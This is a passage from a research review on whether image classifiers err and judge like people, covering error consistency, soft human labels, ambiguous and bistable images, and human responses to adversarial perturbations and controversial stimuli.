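One flaw of breadth is that even a tiny difference between the two directions counts. An observer who gives more answers, or makes more mistakes, will show differences in more pairs. This could explain some of the low breadth of the networks trained on distortions, which were significantly more accurate than people. It can't easily explain the low breadth of the three standard networks, about 0.45, because their accuracy did not differ significantly from people's.

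Caglar and colleagues took the newer models that rank as most human-like on error consistency, including CLIP and a large vision transformer, and combined their answers over all levels of each distortion. The models' breadth was 0.50, compared with 0.92 for people, calculated in the same way. A model can therefore fail on many of the same images as people and still confuse categories differently.

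Caglar and colleagues also examined whether the pattern of confusions predicts how gradually a system fails as images get worse. In the real data, differences in accuracy explained most of the apparent connection. The pattern had a clear effect of its own only in simulations that held accuracy constant. In those simulations, many weak one-way confusions preserved more information about the correct category than a few strong ones.

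### Does learning to generate images make mistakes more human?

Most classifiers are discriminative, meaning they learn only which label goes with which image, while a generative model learns what images look like. Some researchers think human vision is partly generative, comparing what the eye receives with what the brain expects. This idea gained support in 2023, when Jaini and colleagues used the image generator Imagen as a classifier and found that its error consistency with people was 0.31, the highest at the time.

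Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, found a simpler explanation. Imagen shrinks every picture to 64 × 64 pixels before classifying it, which removes fine detail. When they shrank the input to a large version of CLIP, an ordinary discriminative model, in the same way, its error consistency rose from 0.28 to 0.35. Blurring the pictures by a suitable amount raised it to 0.37, but stronger blur lowered it again. The model did not change, and people had seen the pictures without the extra blur.

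Wolff and colleagues suggest that blur helps because human vision also loses fine detail when a picture appears for only 200 ms. The amount of blur that worked best roughly matched the known sensitivity of human vision to fine and coarse patterns in brief views. In Firestone's terms, the blur gives the machine a human limitation. The original model got 78% of the images right, more than people do on average. The blur may also have brought its accuracy down towards theirs, which alone would have allowed a higher score.

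The remaining room for improvement depends on how much people agree with each other on this benchmark. Chang Ortega and colleagues estimate that agreement at about 0.39, which would leave the blurred model only 0.02 below it. Wolff and colleagues say their result halves the remaining gap, which implies a human figure of about 0.43 if they measured the gap from Imagen's score.

Imagen and CLIP differ in architecture, size and training data as well as in what they learn, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of generative training. Chang Ortega and colleagues trained 11 versions of one network, changing only the weight α given to the generative goal. At α = 0 the network learned only to classify, at α = 1 it learned only which images are likely, and at values in between it learned both.

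Error consistency was highest for a mixture with α around 0.5 or 0.6. A mixture also did best in five other comparisons with people, including judgements of how glossy a surface looks and how similar two pictures are, although the best α ranged from 0.3 to 0.8. Generative training can therefore make a network's mistakes more human-like even when the architecture and data stay the same. The best mixtures still scored below Imagen, a much larger model trained on far more data.

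At α = 1, the part of the network that assigns labels received no training, so its labels were essentially random and the poor result is not evidence against generative learning. The informative comparison is between the pure classifier and the mixtures, but these versions differed in accuracy as well as in training goal, so accuracy may explain some of the difference in error consistency.

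## What is the right answer when people disagree about an image?

Suppose five people look at a small photograph, and three answer "cat" while two answer "dog". A majority rule makes "cat" the correct answer. Whether that is fair to a model that answers "dog" depends on why the people disagreed, and there are at least three possible reasons:

- The image supports two readings. It could be a drawing in which the same lines form a cat's head or a dog's, so that both answers are right.
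- Too little information is left. The picture shows a patch of grey fur, and nobody can tell from it which animal stood in front of the camera.
- Two people slipped. The photograph plainly shows a cat, but they clicked the wrong button or weren't paying attention.

Suppose most people label an image "cat" and two disagree. The majority label is the right standard if those two made a mistake. If the image is a drawing that can reasonably be read as something else, using the majority label marks a model wrong for an acceptable answer. If the image is a patch of fur that doesn't show which animal it belongs to, using the majority label rewards a lucky guess.

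*Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella, 2022) defines an image as truly ambiguous if more than one class has a probability above zero, given what the image shows. This covers both the drawing and the fur. It excludes mislabelled images, whose recorded class has a probability of zero, and images that belong to no class at all. Read strictly, the definition includes almost every photograph, because there is always a tiny chance that the "cat" is an unusual dog, so a tester who uses it has to set a minimum probability.

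### Scoring against the whole distribution

Instead of reducing people's answers to one label, a tester can keep the share of people who gave each answer and compare these shares with the model's probabilities. The usual score is cross-entropy. If p(c) is the share of people who chose class c, and q(c) is the model's probability for it, then

cross-entropy = −Σ p(c) ln q(c), summed over the classes.

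A lower score is better. With a single correct label, p is 1 for that label and 0 for the rest, so the score is −ln q(label).

Suppose 60% of people call an image a cat and 40% call it a dog. A confident model gives "cat" a probability of 0.98 and "dog" 0.02. Its score against the human shares is −0.6 ln 0.98 − 0.4 ln 0.02, which is 0.012 + 1.565, or 1.58. The table compares this model with one that matches the human shares exactly and one that leans slightly towards "dog".

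| Model | Cat | Dog | Accuracy, if "cat" is correct | Cross-entropy against "cat" | Cross-entropy against human shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.98 | 0.02 | Right | 0.02 | 1.58 |
| Divided | 0.60 | 0.40 | Right | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Leaning to "dog" | 0.45 | 0.55 | Wrong | 0.80 | 0.72 |

The confident model and the divided model have the same accuracy. The confident model scores better on cross-entropy against the single label, while the divided model scores better on cross-entropy against the shares of people who chose each label. Only the model that leans to "dog" is wrong by the accuracy measure, even though its probabilities are close to those shares.

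The lowest possible score on this image is 0.67, which a model gets if its probabilities match the human shares exactly. On an image that everyone calls a cat, the minimum is 0. A tester who compares scores on different sets of images should therefore subtract the minimum first.

Keeping the share of people who chose each label doesn't show why they disagreed, and it counts careless mistakes the same as considered answers. Suppose one person in 50 carelessly clicks "truck" for an obvious cat, and a model gives "truck" a probability of 1 in 10,000. That click adds a penalty of 0.18 to the model's score, although the model was right to rule out a truck. The tester has to remove careless answers before using the shares as a standard.

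### CIFAR-10H

The best-known dataset recording how people's answers divide on each image is CIFAR-10H, which Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*. It covers all 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, which are 32 pixels wide and belong to ten categories. The researchers chose these images partly because people disagree more about low-resolution pictures. On Mechanical Turk, 2,571 people each sorted 200 images with no time limit, for $1.50. Every 20 trials, an obvious image appeared as an attention check, and the researchers dropped the 14 people who scored below 75% on these checks. That left 511,400 answers, about 51 per image. Most of the uncertainty was in about 30% of the images.

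Peterson and colleagues then trained eight types of network either on the ordinary labels or on the human shares. Training on the human shares raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on other CIFAR-10 images, and from 49.4% to 51.4% on less typical members of the categories, such as zebras for "horse". The effect on confidence was larger, and the networks trained on human shares assigned much lower confidence to their wrong answers.

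To test whether any training that discourages certainty would do the same, the researchers also gave every image in a category the same average shares. A VGG network trained further on ordinary labels had a cross-entropy of 0.54 against people's answers, compared with 0.42 using category averages and 0.34 using each image's own shares. The shares for individual images therefore helped the network predict people's answers better than the averages did.

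The evidence for robustness is much weaker than the title suggests. Under the fast gradient sign method, which computes an adversarial perturbation in a single step, average accuracy was 20.8% for networks trained on ordinary labels and 24.5% for those trained on human shares. Human shares improved accuracy for five of the eight networks, reduced it slightly for two and left one unchanged. A stronger attack, which repeats such steps many times, cut accuracy to 0% with ordinary labels and 1% with human shares.

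Peterson and colleagues also report that training on human shares roughly halved the networks' cross-entropy under the single-step attack and slowed its rise under the repeated one. But a network that is less sure of its wrong answers has a lower cross-entropy even if it makes just as many mistakes.

A partial retest supports this doubt. Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, changed the labels of 900 mostly hard images in a training set of 7,000 and measured three networks' cross-entropy after the single-step attack. The cross-entropy averaged 15.5 with ordinary labels, 8.8 with CIFAR-10H's shares, and 10.2 with uniform labels, which contain no information about the image. The margins of error are wide, but most of the improvement may have come from making the networks less certain, regardless of how people had labelled the images.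 The researchers also tried the repeated attack but found the measurement unstable, so they did not settle whether human shares help against it.

### Test images chosen or made to be ambiguous

In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification*, Sanders, Kriz and colleagues (2022) deliberately looked for unclear images, whereas the CIFAR-10 images were not chosen for their ambiguity. The team searched videos because people publish photographs that show their subject well, while a random moment of a wedding video may show only a corridor. Their dataset, SQUID-E, has 12,000 frames from YouTube videos of 20 kinds of event. For 1,800 of the frames, annotators rated from 0% to 100% how confident they were that the frame came from a video of a given event, such as a wedding. Each of these frames received six ratings.

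The video provides a correct answer that doesn't depend on what anyone can see in the frame. The model CoFormer chose among 504 verbs for frames of parades and protests. It was right on 58% of the frames that people rated above 80%, but on only 23% of those rated between 60% and 80%, and 2% of those rated below 20%. The model was therefore usually wrong even on frames that people found fairly clear.

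Sanders and colleagues also trained a ResNet on ambiguous frames and had it choose among four events. On frames that people rated below 20%, it was right 51% of the time, compared with 34% for a ResNet trained on clear photographs. The network had only four events to choose from, while the annotators had to allow for every event that might produce such a frame, so its accuracy doesn't by itself show that it can recognise events people can't. The right answer also depends on what the tester wants to know, because the video shows which event took place and the ratings show how far the frame supports that conclusion. A model that is 99% sure of "wedding" from a frame of a corridor may be right about the event and still be overconfident.

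Weiss and colleagues generated ambiguous images instead. They trained a network to compress pictures of two classes, such as the digits 0 and 7, into points in two separate clusters. They also trained it to rebuild a picture from any point. Points between the clusters produce pictures that mix the two classes. They used this method to make 10,000 test images of digits and 10,000 of clothing.

The network that generates these images also labels them, using a different part of the network. The researchers left a full human experiment for later, but they checked 300 images from each set themselves and found some failures, such as an obvious 0 that the network had labelled as partly a 1. Classifiers trained only on ordinary digits ranked the two intended digits highest for 32% of the images. After training on similar ambiguous images, they did so for 95%. Classifiers can therefore learn the generator's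 labels, but people might still see only one digit, or none, in the images.

The generated images are more useful for testing supervisors, programs that flag images a classifier is likely to get wrong. Weiss and colleagues compared 16 supervisors using a score on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One that measures how evenly the classifier spreads its probabilities scored 0.97 at picking out ambiguous digits and 0.78 at picking out corrupted ones. Another, which measures how unusual the classifier's internal activity is, scored 0.31 on ambiguous digits and 0.87 on corrupted ones. A developer may need both kinds of supervisor, because ambiguous and corrupted images call for different responses. If a medical scan contains an unfamiliar implant, an expert can probably still read it. If the scan doesn't show enough to decide, the right output is a probability, and the patient can choose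 whether to have more tests.

### Ducks and rabbits

Some images keep two readings however long people look. In the duck-rabbit, a drawing known since the 1890s, the same shape can be seen as a beak or a pair of ears, and people usually report one animal at a time. In *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?* (September 2026), Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues examined whether models that take both images and text do the same. They tested five models from the LLaVA family and four others, including Qwen2-VL-7B. Because the drawing may have been in the models' training data, the researchers also generated 50 images that look like a duck's head one way up and a rabbit's when turned by 90 degrees. For comparison, they made pictures of a duck and a rabbit side by side.

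The models had to list every animal in the image. Turning the duck-rabbit slightly made "rabbit" more likely than "duck". Depending on the model, 37 to 44 of the 50 generated images had a clear switching point. Hints such as "It starts with 'r'" also shifted the answer, but only when the image could be seen as the suggested animal. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, such hints raised the probability of the suggested animal to between 0.23 and 0.43 on ambiguous images, but to no more than 0.05 on images that showed only the other animal.

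Although the instruction asked for every animal, the models nearly always named only one in the ambiguous images. Even at the switching point, answers naming several animals made up only about 10% of the probability of LLaVA-1.5-7B's most likely answers, compared with at least 98% for the side-by-side pictures. All five LLaVA models also counted one object in the ambiguous images and two in the side-by-side pictures. The pattern was weaker for a drawing in which figure and background form a raven and a bear, where three of the five models gave 43% to 51% of the probability to answers naming both animals.

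Takatsuki and colleagues compared the models with earlier human studies and recruited no participants. An AI model, GPT-5-nano, checked that each generated image looked like a duck at one angle and a rabbit at another, so there is no direct evidence of how people would split at the angles in between. All nine models are small and fairly old. The researchers don't claim that the models experience anything like what people do, and the tests don't cover how a person's view of the drawing flips back and forth over time.

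The duck-rabbit is the easiest kind of disagreement for a tester to handle, because "duck" and "rabbit" are both correct and "bottle" is wrong. But a single reply of "duck" doesn't show whether "rabbit" was also a likely answer for the model. To compare the model with the share of people who gave each answer, the tester has to read the model's probabilities or ask it the same question many times.

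### A divided group or an undecided person?

The human shares describe a group, so they can be split even when no one in the group is unsure. Collins and colleagues describe the reverse case, in which everyone is 51% sure of one class and 49% sure of another, but the answers are unanimous because each person may give only one label. The table applies the same idea to three groups of ten people.

| Group | Single answers | Average of stated probabilities |
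|---|---|---|
| All ten are certain of "cat" | Cat 100% | Cat 100% |
| All ten are 60% sure of "cat" and 40% of "dog" | Cat 100% | Cat 60%, dog 40% |
| Six are certain of "cat" and four of "dog" | Cat 60%, dog 40% | Cat 60%, dog 40% |

If each person gives only one label, a group that is unsure looks the same as a group that is certain. Averaging people's probabilities instead makes the unsure group look the same as a group that is split between labels. A tester who wants to tell all three groups apart has to ask each person for probabilities and keep the individual answers.

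Collins and colleagues asked 248 people to estimate class probabilities for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with about six people per image. Participants named the likeliest class and its probability, could add a second, and marked the classes they thought impossible. The spread of these probabilities correlated only moderately (0.60) with the spread of single answers in CIFAR-10H. The instructions asked people to consider how 100 other workers might respond, so the probabilities may partly be guesses about other people's answers.

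Asking people to rate the same images again helps separate differences between people from each person's own inconsistency. Sanders and colleagues had five annotators rate 60 frames again after five months. Each person's old and new ratings had an average correlation of 0.79, compared with 0.67 between different people's ratings. Individual inconsistency therefore accounts for much of the disagreement between people. The rest may come from what people notice, how they use the scale or what they know. For example, someone who had seen news footage of a Japanese princess's wedding could recognise a frame that meant little to other annotators. In that case the minority is right, and neither the majority label nor the share of annotators choosing each label reflects what an informed viewer can see.

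Ambiguous digits provide more evidence of stable differences. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, generated images on which two classifiers disagreed, such as a shape between 3 and 7, and showed nearly 20,000 of them to 400 people. They excluded 154 participants based on their answers to attention checks, so a raw split in people's answers can include many careless ones. The other 246 gave 116,715 answers.

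The researchers then adjusted a network to predict the whole group's answers, and adjusted it further for each person. The personal versions predicted individuals' answers about five percentage points more accurately than the group version, and the extra step helped for 241 of the 246 people. Some of the disagreement must therefore be consistent from one image to the next. It could still come from people's answering habits, such as choosing "8" when in doubt, rather than from differences in what they see.

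*Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability* (2025) applies the same approach to faces. It describes 1,678 images of uncertain facial expressions, judged by 66 people, and proposes that each person places the boundary between expressions differently. If so, there may be no single human answer for a classifier to approximate. Because the faces are generated, there is also no real person whose feelings could determine the right answer.

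### When there are only a few votes

Few datasets have 51 answers per image. Sanders and colleagues acknowledge that their six ratings per frame are too few to show the distribution of human judgements. The table shows how often a small sample would mislead if 60% of people would call an image a cat and 40% a dog.

| Votes | "Dog" wins the majority | Everyone agrees |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 35% | 28% |
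| 5 | 32% | 9% |
| 51 | 7% | Almost never |

Three matching votes are weak evidence that an image is clear. Even with 51 votes, the measured share of "cat" votes has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. A tester can start with a few votes per image and collect more wherever people disagree, but should also recheck some of the unanimous images.

An average score over many images needs far fewer votes per image. Suppose the tester has one randomly chosen person's answer for each image and scores the model by −ln of the probability it gave that answer. On the image that 60% call a cat, the confident model would score 0.02 if the person says "cat" and 3.91 if the person says "dog". Weighted by 60% and 40%, these average 1.58, the same as its score against the full human shares. Over thousands of images, the chance effects of who was picked mostly cancel out, so the tester can tell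 which of two models is closer to people. However, the tester can't work out the lowest possible score from one vote per image, and so can't tell how much a model could still improve.

Asking each person for probabilities gets more information from a small group, but it takes longer. Collins and colleagues estimate that a person took about 32 seconds per image to give a full set of probabilities, compared with 1.8 seconds for a single label in CIFAR-10H. At those rates, six people giving probabilities spend 192 seconds on an image, about twice as long as 51 people giving one label each. The extra time is worthwhile when suitable judges are scarce, as with medical scans, but for pictures of cats and dogs it is quicker to ask more people for one label each.

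## Do adversarial perturbations change what people see?

An adversarial test gives a perturbed image the same label as the original, on the assumption that the perturbation fools models but doesn't affect people. This assumption was plausible for early perturbations, some of which were too faint for a screen to display. Researchers have since tested it on people, using both faint and plainly visible perturbations.

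To test whether adversarial perturbations fool people, researchers need a way to tell when a person has made a mistake. If human judgement defines the correct answer, no image can fool people, as Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the source label, and kept their perturbations small enough that people with unlimited time would generally still give that label. In effect, they compared hurried viewers' answers with the answers careful viewers would give.

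### Photographs seen for 63 milliseconds

Elsayed and colleagues had 38 people sort photographs into one of two classes, such as cat or dog. Each photograph appeared for 63 ms (71 ms in some sessions), followed by a series of noise masks. The perturbation changed pixels by up to 32 levels on a scale of 0 to 255, enough for people to notice. The researchers computed it against ten networks at once, because a perturbation that fools many networks is more likely to fool one it was not designed for. They also blurred each network's input away from the centre, as the eye does.

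Any perturbation makes a photograph noisier, so a drop in accuracy would prove little by itself. The researchers used two controls:

- They turned the perturbation upside down before adding it to the photograph. The amount of change stayed the same, but it no longer lined up with the picture. Flipped perturbations changed the answers of two further networks less than 1.5% of the time.
- They showed pictures for which neither answer was right, such as an airplane perturbed towards "dog" when the choice was between cat and dog. These perturbations were slightly larger, at 40 levels.

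People made more mistakes with the adversarial perturbations than with the flipped ones. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report the same experiment in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* and put the increase at 4 to 9 percentage points. When neither answer was right, people chose the targeted class more than half the time, so the perturbations pushed them towards that class and didn't merely make the pictures harder to see. The effect on networks was much larger. The attacks succeeded 57% to 89% of the time against the two further networks.

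Lack of time may not fully explain people's errors on adversarial images. When Veerabadran and colleagues ran the cat-and-dog version without a time limit, people were wrong on 13.5% of the adversarial images and 8.9% of the controls. The researchers acknowledge that such large perturbations may have covered details people need to tell cats from dogs. If so, hidden details may also have caused part of the effect in brief views.

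### Guessing the machine's label

*Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) reports eight experiments in which people could look at images for as long as they liked. The experiments used five sets of images from earlier studies. Some images were meaningless patterns that networks confidently label as objects, and others were digits, photographs or 3D objects with visible perturbations. In most of the experiments, people guessed which label a machine had given. When they chose between the machine's label for a pattern and a random label, they picked the machine's label 74% of the time.

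For the other experiments, Zhou and Firestone mainly reported how many people agreed with the machine more often than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) object in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that this hides how often people agreed. With 48 images and 48 possible labels, a person guessing blindly would match the machine about once, so anyone with two matches counted as above chance. They calculated that about 45% of blindfolded participants would have counted as above chance, and they recalculated the results as average agreement.

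| Task | People above chance | Average agreement with the machine | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns, two labels | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Patterns, 48 labels ("What is this?") | 90% | 10% | 2% |
| Perturbed digits, nine labels | 89% | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs with a perturbed corner, two labels | 87% | 73% | 50% |
| Perturbed 3D objects, two labels | 83% | 60% | 50% |

The experiment with digits shows that agreement can reveal little about what people see. Participants could not choose the original digit, so someone who plainly saw a 4 still had to name another number. The 16% agreement could have occurred even if everyone recognised the original.

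How often people agree with a network also depends on which other labels they can choose from. One pattern, which a network classified as "volcano", contains a bright orange curve. Dujmović and colleagues offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as alternatives, which can also include such a curve. Across ten patterns, agreement was 28.5% with competing labels like these and 49.8% with random ones, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers picked the competing labels to be difficult, so 28.5% isn't a typical rate either. But the network was more than 99% confident with all 1,000 ImageNet labels available, including these. People could apparently use the colour or shape to narrow down the labels but not to single one out.

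Dujmović and colleagues made new patterns resembling television static to fool two networks, and people matched them to the networks' labels no better than chance. Zhou and Firestone had suggested that people may miss some perturbations only because their eyes can't resolve them. That may be true of the faintest ones, but Dujmović and colleagues point out that the same algorithm produced both patterns that people could match to a label and patterns that they could not.

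Zhou and Firestone distinguish between looking like something and looking to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one. Most of their results concern likeness, whereas a robustness test has to measure whether people would change their minds about what the picture shows.

### Faint perturbations and unlimited time

Veerabadran and colleagues used much smaller perturbations of 2, 4, 8 or 16 levels, which are typical of tests on models. In three experiments, each with nearly 400 people, participants viewed two versions of the same photograph side by side for as long as they wanted. They then picked the version that looked more like a cat, for example, even if both showed an omelette. The original object gave them no reason to prefer either version, so even a very weak influence could affect their choice.

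In one experiment, the second version had the same perturbation, mirrored. In another, the researchers perturbed the two versions towards different classes and alternated which class they asked about. People's choices changed with the question, so they weren't simply picking the cleaner picture.

Averaged over the four perturbation sizes, people chose the predicted version about 54% to 56% of the time. With the smallest perturbations and two target classes, people chose it 52% of the time, while a network that the researchers had not used to make the images chose it 85.3% of the time. The 52% could mean that the perturbation determined 4 in every 100 choices and people guessed on the other 96. By the same calculation, it determined about 71 in every 100 of the network's choices.

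This is a real bias, but it doesn't show that people saw a different object. Someone can pick the more cat-like of two omelettes and still see both as omelettes. When people classified single perturbed pictures, they made few mistakes even at 16 levels, so a tester can usually keep the source label for perturbations of this size. The bias might matter for a picture people already disagree about, because a shift of a few points could change the majority.

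### Images made with adversarially trained models

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo obtained a far larger effect by computing the perturbations with a different kind of model. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023), they compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with three adversarially trained versions. To make people see a dog as a bird, for example, they would:

1. start from a photograph of a dog;
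2. calculate how to adjust each pixel so that the model's probability for "bird" rises, and change them all slightly;
3. scale the total change back if it exceeds a cap on the ℓ2 distance;
4. repeat steps 2 and 3 between 200 and 2,000 times, depending on the cap.

The main results used a distance cap of 30, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, and random noise of size 30 hardly affects human recognition. A change of 30 spread evenly across the image would shift every pixel value by about 20 levels out of 255, which is less than the limit in the brief-viewing experiment. But the cap also allows large changes to a few pixels. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple at a distance of 19, which would be within the cap.

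The researchers recruited 119 people on Mechanical Turk. Each image appeared for 200 ms without a mask, and participants then chose among nine animal categories with no time limit. The perturbations came from a model trained to resist changes of up to 3, a tenth of the cap. When the perturbations were designed only to move the model away from the source label, about 90% of human answers no longer matched that label. People who recognised nothing and guessed among the nine categories would miss the source label 89% of the time, so this figure is less informative than it looks.

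The stronger evidence comes from images made to look like a particular category. People chose the intended category 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected from guessing. Perturbations from the ordinary ResNet-50 had no such effect, and neither did blending in a photograph of the target category under the same cap. People still chose the intended category 55% of the time when the process started from an arbitrary internet photograph, and 70% of the time when it started from random noise.

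The original category was among the options, yet most people chose a different one that the researchers had picked in advance. This is a much stronger effect than a bias between two equally poor answers. Brief viewing is also unlikely to explain the result, since the disruption was much the same in follow-up tests with viewing times between 100 and 800 ms. Participants had to choose one of nine animals, so the experiment doesn't show what they would have called the picture unprompted.

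A perturbation can change people's answers only if it adds or removes features that they use. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) found that common attacks produce images that fool people, so people's answers no longer match the label used to score the model.

### Do these models share people's category boundaries?

Adversarially trained models might divide up images as people do, though these results don't establish that. If a small change to a picture switches both the model's label and most people's from "dog" to "bird", the boundary between the two categories might lie in about the same place for both.

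Gaziv and colleagues say that adversarial training closed most of the gap between people and models in sensitivity to small perturbations. It typically took a perturbation about twice as large to disrupt people as much as a second model of the same type. They don't claim that their models find every small change that would alter human judgements, or that every change the models find would do so.

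Later work also supports a partial match between models and people. *L-WISE* (2024) used adversarially trained models to predict which images people would find difficult, and to alter images to make them easier for people to categorise. People who learned new categories with these methods did better afterwards on unaltered images.

All of this could be true even if the model's boundaries between categories differed from people's. Pushing a picture far enough towards "bird" may produce feathers and a beak that any reasonable observer would recognise. A model and a person can agree about such a picture and still disagree about many less clear ones. To test whether they share a boundary, researchers need images that a model with a different boundary would probably classify differently from people.

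### Images on which two models disagree

In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) propose testing models on images that two models classify in clearly different ways. If model A classifies an image as a 3 and model B classifies it as a 7, at least one of them must be wrong. The researchers ask people about each image after making it, so they don't need to assume that a source label survived the perturbation.

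In its simplest form, the score for how controversial an image x is takes the lower of two probabilities:

controversy = min(probability of "3" from model A, probability of "7" from model B).

If classifier A assigns "3" a probability of 0.9 and classifier B assigns "7" a probability of 0.8, the score is 0.8, the lower of the two. An algorithm starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels to raise the score.

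Ordinary test images are a weak way to tell accurate models apart, because such models nearly always agree on them. A network might also distinguish pets from wild animals by traces of the camera, since owners often photograph pets with phones and professionals photograph wild animals with better equipment. It could match human answers on photographs like its training data without relying on anything people use. Controversial images don't have to resemble the training data, so a model can't predict human answers to them just by learning the labels of similar photographs.

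Golan and colleagues made images that two classifiers would label differently, for classifiers of handwritten digits and of the small photographs in CIFAR-10. When both were ordinary classifiers, people usually couldn't recognise anything in the images, which counts against both models. Adversarially trained models predicted human judgements of the CIFAR-10 images better than ordinary classifiers did, but no model predicted a person's answers as well as other people's answers did.

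Unrecognisable images are a less direct test of category boundaries, because classifiers learn to tell objects apart, not to reject things that aren't objects. Reznik and colleagues therefore used BigGAN, which generates a picture from a list of numbers, to keep their pictures closer to recognisable objects. They tested all six possible pairs of four adversarially trained classifiers (ResNet-101, ConvNeXt-L, ViT-B and Swin-L). For each pair, a search algorithm tried 22 lists at a time, moved towards those that made the two classifiers disagree more confidently, and repeated this up to 500 times.

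Ten of the 60 participants judged each of the 1,008 images, with no time limit. They chose between the two models' labels and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. The table compares how well each model predicted a participant's answer with how well the majority of the other nine participants did. Each model's score is for the images made to set it against another model.

| Answers included | Model | Majority of other participants |
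|---|---|---|
| All answers | 48.6–51.3% | 85.0–86.8% |
| Only answers given as certain | 48.0–52.6% | 92.6–93.5% |

Even on images where all ten participants agreed, the models matched their answer only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time. Guessing by participants therefore can't explain the models' failure to predict people's answers.

The design makes the four scores average 50%, but individual scores can still be far from 50%. Reznik and colleagues simulated participants whose preferences followed one of the models, with as much disagreement among them as among real people. That model then scored 85.5% to 87.9%, which would leave the other three averaging about 38%. No model scored that high with real participants, so none of the four captures how people divide these images.

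Taking confidence into account gave slightly better results for ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L, whose preferences had a weak positive relation to people's. This is consistent with models and people partly agreeing, but not with their having the same boundaries.

The result may not apply to Gaziv and colleagues' models. Reznik's four classifiers were trained to resist changes of up to four levels in each pixel, whereas Gaziv's main model was trained to resist changes within a limited ℓ2 distance. Gaziv and colleagues found that models trained with a per-pixel limit were significantly worse at steering people towards a chosen category. Nobody has settled whether models trained with an ℓ2 limit would do better on Reznik's test.

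### Seventeen models that the search did not target

The search could show each of the four models thousands of candidate pictures and keep those that exposed its peculiarities. Nobody can do this to a person, so the comparison between models and people is uneven, and individual people may have similar weaknesses that no experiment has found.

The 17 other models that Reznik and colleagues tested avoid this problem, because they weren't used to make or select the images. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, a little over halfway from chance to the 81.3% agreement between participants. Much of the four original models' failure was therefore specific to the models under attack, and the same four scored 64.6% to 72.0% on images made with pairs of the others. But a gap of 14 percentage points remains even without a direct attack. Individual differences between people can't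 explain this gap, because the models were compared with single participants and not with a majority.

Among the 17 models, robustness, measured as accuracy under attack, had no significant relation to agreement with people, although with so few models the study could have missed a modest one.

None of these percentages measures how often a model would disagree with people about ordinary photographs. Suppose two models each match people on 98 of 100 photographs and miss different ones. They disagree with each other on four photographs, and each matches people on two of those, so both would score 50% on a test made up of those four. If two much worse models each matched people on only 70 photographs and missed different ones, they would disagree on 60 and also score 50% on those. A score near chance on controversial images shows that a model's boundaries differ from people's, but not how many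 ordinary photographs the difference affects.

The forced average does not apply to the 17 models, but they were still judged on pictures selected to make similarly trained models disagree. Participants also had to choose one of two labels even if neither seemed right, and some of the pictures are hard to describe. On ordinary photographs, most of which are clear, both the models and the participants would probably agree more.

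A model's rank can also depend on which images are included. In Golan's experiment with CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained models predicted human judgements better than an ordinary VGG-16 classifier on controversial and ordinary images combined. On the ordinary images alone, VGG-16 predicted them best of all seven models.

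## What if a perturbation changes the correct label?

Researchers usually limit the size of an adversarial perturbation by its ℓ∞ distance, the largest change to any pixel value. The usual limit for CIFAR-10 is 8 levels on the scale from 0 to 255, written 8/255. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), a benchmark for AI systems that try to break classifiers' defences, uses this limit for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For MNIST's handwritten digits it uses 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, almost ten times as large.

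A classifier's robust accuracy is the share of test images for which it returns the source label on every version within the limit. Nobody can try every version, so testers run a strong attack and count the images for which the classifier still returns the source label. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) notes that this gives only an upper bound, because a better attack might change the classifier's answer on more images. The score can also be too low, because it assumes that the source label is correct for every version within the limit. A classifier is therefore marked wrong for changing its answer even if the picture now shows something else. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) state this assumption explicitly for CIFAR-10 in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, reasoning that people can't see changes of up to 8/255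 and so would still give the image the same label.

### Oversensitivity and excessive invariance

Tramèr and colleagues define two ways for a classifier to fail within a limit ε. Let x be an image that the classifier f labels correctly, x* an altered version and O the human oracle.

- Oversensitivity: f(x*) ≠ f(x), with ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε. The classifier changes its answer after a small change to the image.
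- Excessive invariance: f(x*) = f(x), with ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε, but O(x*) differs from O(x) and is not ⊥ (unlabelable). People see a different class and the classifier keeps its old answer.

The first definition doesn't mention the oracle, so it describes a fault only under the same premise, that people would still give the perturbed image its source label. If that premise holds, excessive invariance can't occur within the perturbation limit, but if it fails, some of the answers that testers record as oversensitive are correct.

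The same defect can cause both failures, as Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) show with an artificial task in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*. Each input is a list of 500 numbers that marks a point on one of two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. The classifier has to tell which sphere the point is on, and it does so by measuring the distance from the centre, but it ignores ten of the 500 numbers. An attacker can slide a point around the outer sphere until much of its distance lies in those ten numbers. The classifier then underestimates the distance and wrongly switches its answer to "inner". An attacker can also push a point from the inner sphere outwards along the ten numbers until it reaches the outer one, and the classifier still answers "inner". A tester who looks only for changed answers would miss this second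 failure.

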